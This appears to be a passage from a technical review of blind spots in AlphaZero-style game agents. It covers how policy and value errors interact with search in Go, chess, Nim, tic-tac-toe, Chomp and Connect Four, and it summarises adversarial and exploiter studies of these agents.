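The low first estimate is consistent with the policy head's mistake. Weighting each move's estimated winning chance by its policy probability gives an average of 23.0%, close to the value head's 21.6%. The right move has an average policy probability of only 16.9%, so its good result adds little to the total. The value head's estimate is therefore roughly what one would expect for a player who usually misses the solution. A one-move search is enough to reveal the better option if it tries the right move.

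Sandmann and colleagues then measured how much the bad prior hurts Leela's play. They ran Leela's search with its normal policy and again with the policy from one layer earlier, keeping the value head the same. The table gives the share of forgotten puzzles in which Leela played the right first move.

| Positions searched | Normal policy | Policy from one layer earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
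| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The zero is true by definition, since these are the puzzles that the normal policy gets wrong. Only the policy differs between the columns, so the gap between them measures how much the worse prior lowers accuracy. It shrinks from 22 percentage points at eight positions to almost nothing at 2,048. The last layer is still useful overall, since the earlier policy solves only 76.7% of the puzzles that the full network solves without search.

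The failures that remain after a longer search are mostly value errors. With the search settings used in training, Leela gave the most visits to a wrong move in 49 of the forgotten puzzles, or 0.6%. In most of the 49, the value head rated the position after the right move as losing, so the search soon stopped exploring that move.

Search could find the solutions to these puzzles fairly easily. Sandmann and colleagues included only puzzles in which the policy head gave each of the player's later moves a prior above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. The first move had a median prior of 15.9%, so a three-move solution would take about 25 visits to reach even if all the moves looked equal in value. Leela's default settings also flatten the priors, turning a ratio of 50 to 1 into about 18 to 1. A capture in Go that depends on four moves with priors of 1% each is far harder to find.

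### How search can overturn a wrong value

Search can also overcome a very wrong value estimate, as a Go program for life-and-death problems shows. In these problems, the player must find out whether a particular group can live. In *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers*, Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed a solver that combines MCTS with a small AlphaZero-style network. The solver ends a line as soon as the group is permanently safe or captured, so exact results enter the tree early. It also works out which part of the board each result depends on, and ignores the opponent's moves elsewhere.

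In one problem, Black can live by using a technique called *ishinoshita* ("under the stones"). Black lets White capture several stones, then plays on the emptied points to capture White's stones. In one line, the network wrongly favoured White in two consecutive positions, giving White a value of 0.99 in the first and Black −0.61 in the second. The search gradually revised its averages and, after 522,342 positions, proved that Black lives. Shih and colleagues suspect that the training games contained too few examples of the technique.

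In a second problem, the policy head did fairly well, ranking the right first move second with a prior of 11%. But after that move, the value head rated the position 0.99 for the losing side. The search eventually lowered this to −0.95 and solved the problem after 251,137 positions. The main fault was in the value estimate, so checking only the network's preferred moves would have missed it.

A third problem shows how much search a modest error in the prior can waste. At one point, the policy head gave 24% to a move that works only slowly and 13% to one with a much shorter solution. The solver ran about 300,000 simulations on the slower move before switching.

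Shih and colleagues also tested a version that stores proven local results and reuses them wherever the same stones recur. This cut the search to about a thirtieth in the third problem and about an eleventh in the other two. KataGo's bias correction, described earlier, also shares information between similar positions, but it shares error estimates instead of proofs.

These examples can't show how often search overcomes a wrong value, because Shih and colleagues chose them from 83 problems that the solver had solved. The better version failed to solve another 23 problems in the same collection within five minutes. The solver's task is also easier than KataGo's, since the solver only has to settle the fate of one group.

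Search also does not always move an estimate towards the truth. *Diversifying AI* (2023) tested a quickly trained AlphaZero on chess positions composed to confuse computers. In one, White can draw with several king moves. The network alone predicted a win for White, and the search changed that to a loss. The policy head gave every legal move about the same prior, so it did not guide the search either.

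With a million simulations per position, this AlphaZero solved 3.6% of one set of such positions and 11.8% of a second set of longer puzzles. The researchers then let self-play games start from the puzzle positions, without giving the solutions, and the success rates rose to 96.2% and 76.5%. The network could therefore learn to solve most of the positions it had failed. In the longer puzzles, a single wrong move counts as a failure. Adding starting positions from partway through the solutions and choosing moves more randomly raised the success rate on these puzzles to 94.1%.

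*Diversifying AI* also tried to get more ideas from the search without changing how it works. The researchers trained ten players within one network and rewarded nine of them for playing differently from the rest. Each player searched each puzzle separately, and a rule based on the search results chose between their answers. On 200 puzzles known to be hard for chess engines, the ten players together solved about 9% more than the main player alone, even with 100 million simulations per player. This may help with either fault, because the players differ in both their priors and their value estimates. However, ten searches take ten times as much computation as one.

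### A correct map with an outdated network

In *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) tested AlphaZero agents with an outdated network. They trained the agents to cross a small maze with two walls, each with one opening, and then moved the openings. The search used the exact layout of the new maze, but the network had trained only on the old one. As in Go, any error had to come from the network or the limits of the search.

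When both openings switched sides, the standard agent did badly, and more search hardly helped within the range tested. The old route now ended at a wall. An agent that walks into a wall stays where it is, and the value head still rated that square highly because it used to lead to the exit. The only penalty in the search was a 5% discount for each wasted step, so the apparent value of walking into the wall took about 14 attempts to fall by half.

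When Tamassia and Böhmer replaced the outdated policy head's priors with an equal exploration bonus for every move, the agent improved in only some of the mazes. The value head was still wrong, and spreading the visits more evenly kept the search shallow.

Three changes together made the agent nearly perfect, even with little search. The first removed the exploration bonus, so the search followed the highest estimates deep into the maze. The second kept the useful part of the search tree after each step instead of starting again. The third blocked any path that returned to a square it had already visited. Without the third change, performance fell almost to zero at every search budget tested. Leaving out either of the other two hurt performance most when the agent had little search.

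These results support deeper search when the values are wrong, but only some of them carry over to Go. Superko already forbids repeated board positions, so KataGo has no such loops to block. A greedy search in a small maze soon reaches the wall that exposes the error, while on a Go board KataGo can play dozens of reasonable moves elsewhere without bringing the capture of its ring any closer.

### Which fault explains the ring losses

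In the ring positions, the value head is clearly wrong, but it's less clear how much the priors contribute. They probably matter, given how much search KataGo needed for even the short traps. Wu considers the gift attack an error of both heads.

Researchers could measure each head's contribution by swapping policies, as Sandmann and colleagues did. KataGo's developers publish networks from before and after the training on rings, so a modified search could take its priors from one and its values from the other, though nobody seems to have published such a test. Either swap alone might save many of the rings, because better priors would lead the search to the capture sooner and better values would reveal the danger before the search got there. The number of visits each version needed on the same lost positions would show which fault does more harm.

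## Whether such blind spots go beyond cyclic groups and beyond Go

The cyclic attack works on several independent Go programs, but they all play the same game and learned it in much the same way. If misjudging cyclic groups is one case of a general weakness, networks trained by self-play should misjudge rare positions in other games too. Researchers can measure this exactly in games small enough to solve.

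### Every position in tic-tac-toe

Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues trained an AlphaZero agent on 500,000 games of tic-tac-toe (*Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, 2023). It soon played optimally against a perfect opponent. They then calculated the squared difference between its value head's output and the true result for every legal position. Values run from −1 to +1, so the largest possible squared error is 4, and a squared error above 1 occurs only if the network rates the losing side as ahead.

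About 4% of the positions had errors above 3, which means the network gave the losing side more than an 86% chance of winning. The errors were largest in positions that rarely or never came up in training. They averaged 1.44 there, while predicting a draw everywhere would give an error of at most 1. When the researchers started training games from random positions instead of the empty board, the large errors almost disappeared. The network was therefore big enough to learn the right values and had only lacked the examples.

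None of this showed in the agent's results. A game of tic-tac-toe lasts at most nine moves, so even the 25 simulations used in training can often reach the end of the game. In many positions where the value head wrongly predicted a loss, the policy head already gave the highest probability to the winning move. Grupen and colleagues did not vary the amount of search, so their experiment shows that search can hide value errors but not how much search is needed.

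To find errors in larger games, a trained agent was made to play its least favoured move on every turn for 100,000 games. This produced 10,241 endgame positions with errors above 1 in tic-tac-toe on a 4×4 board and 52,768 in Connect Four. In the 4×4 game, three separately trained agents all misjudged the positions badly, much as independent Go programs all misjudge rings.

Grupen and colleagues reduced the average error on these positions by 55% in the 4×4 game and 45% in Connect Four with two changes to training. For each position, they added the rotated, reflected or colour-swapped copy whose value differed most from the original's. They also sometimes used the value head to choose the move. The remaining average errors, 1.20 and 1.29, were still larger than the error from predicting a draw every time.

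### Nim, where partial clues are useless

In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To find the winner, split each heap into powers of two. If every power occurs an even number of times, the player to move loses against best play. Otherwise that player can win by making all the totals even. Here are five heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9 counters:

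| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Three totals are odd, so the player to move can win. The only winning move takes seven counters from the heap of nine, which leaves two there and changes the totals to 0, 2, 2 and 4. Taking eight leaves one counter and totals of 0, 2, 1 and 5, so the opponent wins.

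Parity, meaning whether a total is odd or even, depends on every heap in a Nim position at once. A Go player who can see most of the board can usually guess who is ahead, but Zhou and Riis point out that hiding a small part of a Nim position can leave no clue to the winner. Functions like parity are hard for neural networks to learn because the networks normally improve by picking up partial clues first.

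Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style agents on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. The value head predicted the winner correctly in about 90% of positions with five heaps, just over 60% with six, and about 50% with seven, which is no better than chance. The seven-heap game has only 645,120 positions, fewer than KataGo searches to choose one move at its highest settings.

They then searched individual positions with up to 4,194,304 simulations. The table shows how many visits the only winning move received, calculated from their percentages. The first position is the one above, and the second has heaps of 1, 3, 3, 5, 4 and 10.

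| Simulations | Five heaps: visits to the winning move | Six heaps: visits to the winning move |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 3 |
| 256 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 3 |
| 65,536 | 1 | About 35,000 |
| 4,194,304 | About 9 | About 4.2 million |

Search corrected the error with six heaps, somewhere between 1,024 and 65,536 simulations, but never with five. The policy head gave 97.4% to the losing move that takes eight counters, so a bad prior is part of the explanation. But the search had tried the winning move once within the first 64 simulations, and it would have returned to that move at once if the value head had scored the resulting position as a win. The value head must therefore have misjudged the position too.

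The five-heap game has only 3,840 positions. A program that solved each position once would find the winning move with less than a thousandth of the simulations the search used. So even in a game this small, knowing the exact rules guarantees very little at a practical search budget.

In the opening position with seven heaps, the search also failed to settle on a winning move after four million simulations. The policy head gave all moves similar priors, and the value head rated all the resulting positions as about even. (Zhou and Riis list taking seven counters from the heap of nine as one of the three winning moves, but the right number is three.)

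Two control experiments tested whether parity caused the errors. In the first, Zhou and Riis replaced the five-heap agent's networks with lookup tables, which store a separate entry for each position. The tables chose the right move about twice as often as the policy head, but their value estimates were no more accurate than the value head's. This result supports parity as the explanation for the policy errors more than for the value errors.

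In the second control, each player had separate heaps. The best strategy is then to remove one counter at a time, and the agent learned it within ten rounds of training. But that game is much simpler, so the agent's success is only weak evidence about parity in particular.

The difficulty in Nim also differs from the one Wu suggests for rings. Counting liberties step by step is a good shortcut that fails on a rare shape, but Nim has no good shortcut.

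### Chomp and Connect Four against exact solvers

In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board and removing it and every square below it, to its right, or both. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained agents on Chomp and Connect Four, then used exact solvers to check every move in 60 of each agent's games against itself. They also tested an extra training signal that pushed the policy head towards the solver's best moves but left the search unchanged.

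| Game | Training | Best moves in its own games | Games without a mistake | Best moves in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp 9×10 | Standard | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 50.0% |
| Chomp 9×10 | With solver's moves | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 100% |
| Chomp 10×11 | Standard | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 40.0% |
| Chomp 10×11 | With solver's moves | 100% | 60 of 60 | 82.9% |
| Connect Four | Standard | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 58.9% |
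| Connect Four | With solver's moves | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 76.8% |

The figures in the last column are rough because they come from only 34 to 56 positions per game. The Connect Four scores are also strict, because the solver ranks faster wins and slower defeats higher. A winning move therefore counts as a mistake if a faster win was available.

On both Chomp boards, the standard agent made a mistake on the first move of every game. It ran 800 simulations per move, and the larger board has 110 possible first moves, only one of which wins. Spread evenly, that is about seven visits per move. The agent played reliably only late in the game, when few squares were left and the search could probably reach the end. On square boards, by contrast, it played perfectly in the games that Kong and colleagues checked. The winning strategy there is simple, since the player only has to leave two arms of equal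 length and then copy the opponent's moves on the other arm.

The 10×11 agent that learned from the solver made no mistakes in its own games but still missed the best move in 6 of 35 random positions. Because it played perfectly from the start, it stayed in familiar positions, so testing it only on its own games would not have revealed these errors.

Kong and colleagues also measured how often the result of a self-play game misrepresents a position. The standard agent won from 14.4% of the Connect Four positions it should have lost from, because its opponent, a copy of itself, failed to take advantage. A value head trained on such games would learn to evaluate those positions as wins.

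These agents trained on only 7,000 games for Chomp and 14,000 for Connect Four, whereas Grupen and colleagues used 7.5 million for Connect Four. Longer training might remove many of the mistakes. Kong and colleagues also kept the number of simulations fixed, so their results don't show whether a deeper search would have found the winning first move.

### An opponent trained against AlphaZero

Researchers don't know the true values in large games, but they can train an opponent to look for a strong agent's mistakes. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) did this in *Approximate Exploitability* with a method called approximate best response, which trains a new agent, the exploiter, against a fixed opponent in much the same way as the attack on KataGo. They used it to estimate how much an agent would lose to its worst possible opponent.

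They tested it on a copy of AlphaZero they had trained themselves. In Go, the exploiter learned to beat this agent at every search setting they tried, though it took much longer to learn when the agent searched more. Wang and colleagues cite the 2022 version of the paper, in which the exploiter won 90% of games against the agent without search and 65% against the agent with 800 visits. They estimate that with 800 visits the agent plays at least as well as a top-200 professional and may be superhuman.

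The exploit resembles the passing attack on KataGo. The exploiter keeps playing until the board is almost full. Both sides then pass, and the exploiter wins because the automatic scoring leaves dead stones on the board. Timbers and colleagues suspect that their agent had seen similar final boards only at the start of its training and later stopped evaluating them as lost.

In one game, the agent made a losing move even though its search had revealed the error. The policy head gave passing such a low prior that the search did not explore it until the very end. The value head then rated the position after the pass at 1.0, a certain win, which drew many visits. Further search lowered the estimate to 0.23, but by then passing had so many visits that the agent chose it.

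The passing attack on KataGo stopped working at 32 visits, but that adversary had trained only against victims without search. Timbers and colleagues trained their exploiter against opponents that searched, and it succeeded at 800 visits. This suggests that an exploit of this kind can survive much more search if the attacker trains against opponents that use it.

The chess results are weaker. The exploiter beat an early version of the chess agent, saved after 50,000 training steps, but none saved after 100,000 or more. This is poor evidence that the later versions were safe, because the exploiter never won a game against them and so had almost nothing to learn from. The chess agent was also not very strong, since with search it could beat Stockfish at level 5 but no higher.

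### Adding meaningless stones in Go

An attacker can also edit a position directly and see whether the agent's judgement changes when it shouldn't. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, added one stone, or one of each colour, to settled parts of a Go board. They accepted only additions that changed the winning chance by at most 10 percentage points, as estimated by KataGo with 800 simulations. An attack on the agent's choice of move succeeded if the move it chose after the edit reduced its winning chance by at least 50 points.

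The table gives the share of 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games in which Lan and colleagues found at least one such position for KataGo.

| KataGo's simulations | One added stone | Up to two added stones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% |

Small searches did not help. The attack with one stone worked in three more games at five simulations than without search, though with only 19 games, that increase could easily be chance. At 50 simulations, the search had begun to find the right moves. The test doesn't show what would happen at thousands of visits, where the ring attack still works.

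A whole game counted towards these percentages if there was a failure on even one of its edited positions, and each game had about 600,000 of them on average. The percentages therefore don't measure how often KataGo makes mistakes.

Lan and colleagues had three amateurs, ranked 2 kyu, 3 dan and 5 dan, look at 100 examples of the mistakes with the correct move shown as a hint. The amateurs recognised all of the losing moves chosen without search, but only 70% of those chosen with search. This suggests that experienced amateurs can easily recognise many of the mistakes once they are shown the correct move. It doesn't establish that the mistakes are obvious even to beginners, as Lan and colleagues describe them, because all three players were well above beginner level.

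Part of the cause is the order of moves. KataGo's network receives the most recent moves as well as the board, and the added stones replace the last real moves in that history. In one example, the network found the right reply again when its input showed that the opponent had just played nearby. When Lan and colleagues averaged the policy over two move orders, the attack's success rate without search fell from 84% to 58% with one added stone and from 100% to 89% with two. The attack therefore exposes a weakness in how the network uses the game's history, as well as any misjudgement of the stones themselves.

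The two-stone attack that fooled KataGo also fooled the networks of Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI in at least 96% of games when they played without search. A version of the method worked in 10 of 20 games of NoGo, a relative of Go in which captures are forbidden.

### Equivalent positions in chess

The rules of chess make some pairs of positions equivalent. For example, if a player has only one legal move, making it cannot change who should win. A program that evaluates the positions before and after that move very differently must be wrong about at least one of them, even if nobody knows the true value.

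*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied four such checks to Leela Chess Zero with 400 evaluations per position. Leela's values run from −1 to +1, so a difference of 0.5 equals 25 percentage points in the expected score.

| Check | Positions | Difference above 0.25 | Difference above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 0.6% | 0.09% |
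| Play Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 400,000 | 0.01% | Below 0.01% |

Large contradictions are rare but can affect real games. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at zero, because White could now force checkmate.

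More search reduced the number of contradictions, but less than proportionally. Increasing the evaluations eightfold, from 400 to 3,200, cut the number to between a third and about a seventh of what it was, depending on the check and threshold. Fluri and colleagues found that the logarithm of the number of contradictions falls almost linearly with the logarithm of the amount of search. If that trend continued, removing 99.9% of the contradictions would take between 2,000 and 480,000 times as much search.

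An attacker can find these failures faster than random testing. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the most promising positions, to look for boards that Leela judged differently after rotation or reflection. At 1,600 evaluations, the difference exceeded 0.5 for between 0.2% and 0.5% of the boards from the genetic algorithm, compared with 0.05% of the random sample.

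Stockfish also failed all four kinds of check, both with its neural network and with an older evaluation function that experts wrote by hand. Inconsistent evaluation therefore also occurs without AlphaZero-style training or Monte Carlo tree search. Engines also struggle with some forced mates, such as Plaskett's puzzle. Those positions are hard for people too, whereas a chess novice can recognise that a reflected board is the same position.

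### Earlier failures in Go and their hand-built remedies

Go programmers had run into similar problems before the ring attack. In a ladder, the diagonal chase described earlier, a search may have to follow dozens of nearly forced moves to reach the result, and the network has to relate two far corners of the board. KataGo therefore works out which stones can be captured in a ladder and marks them in the network's input. Wang and colleagues mention this feature among KataGo's hand-engineered additions.

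The liberty inputs for very large groups and the hand-made training positions for the flying dagger opening are similarly specific remedies. The flying dagger shows that a blind spot can occur without a strange shape. Strong players play this opening, but its variations are so complicated that self-play can miss the important ones.

For the ladder input, KataGo uses the exact rules to calculate a ladder's result before the main search reaches the capture, and gives that result to the network so that every estimate in the tree can take it into account. An input with the full liberty count of every group might do the same for rings, if miscounted liberties cause the network's errors there. But someone has to notice a weakness before they can write an input for it, and a program can't have an input for every pattern that its network might misjudge.

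### Positions that an opponent can force

Many of these positions would never arise in a normal game. Grupen and colleagues reached theirs by making an agent play its worst moves. Fluri and colleagues randomly generated the boards without pawns. Wang and colleagues object that Lan and colleagues' positions are unrealistic because the recorded history implies that KataGo has just played a seemingly pointless move. They add that an attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves could simply make it resign.

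Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no way to steer an agent into their positions. The cyclic adversary does this using only legal moves from an empty board, so the weakness it exposes is much more serious. Timbers and colleagues' exploiter also has to play a full game, but its wins depend on a scoring convention that human players would not use.

Zhou and Riis distinguish two standards of skill that help separate these cases. A champion can get the best possible result from the normal starting position, while an expert finds the best move in every legal position. Suppose a game of Nim starts with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The first player wins by taking both counters from the larger heap. After that, every move removes a single counter, so neither player can make a mistake. An agent that has memorised this opening move is a champion, even if it can't tell who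 is winning in any other position.

AlphaZero-style training aims at the champion standard, which disregards failures on positions that never arise. The ring attack counts as a failure under this standard because KataGo loses to it from the normal starting position. In a game like Go, the opponent chooses half the moves, so an agent can keep to familiar positions only if it knows how to stop the opponent from leaving them. The standard Chomp agents also fail to meet it, since they miss the winning move on an untouched board.

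Rare errors can matter more to an attacker than to an ordinary player. In the chess test, 0.03% of positions showed a difference above 0.5 after Leela's recommended move. If a game gave Leela 40 such decisions and they were independent, about one game in 80 would contain a difference that large. That is a minor problem for a person using Leela to analyse games. But an attacker needs to reach one of these positions reliably through legal play, and a random sample can't show whether that is possible.

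The experiments described here do not establish whether a strong chess engine has such blind spots. The exploiter that Timbers and colleagues trained could not learn in chess because it lost every game. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in Go by training their exploiter gradually. Using the same approach against a current Leela network would be a much better test of whether chess has anything like the cyclic attack.
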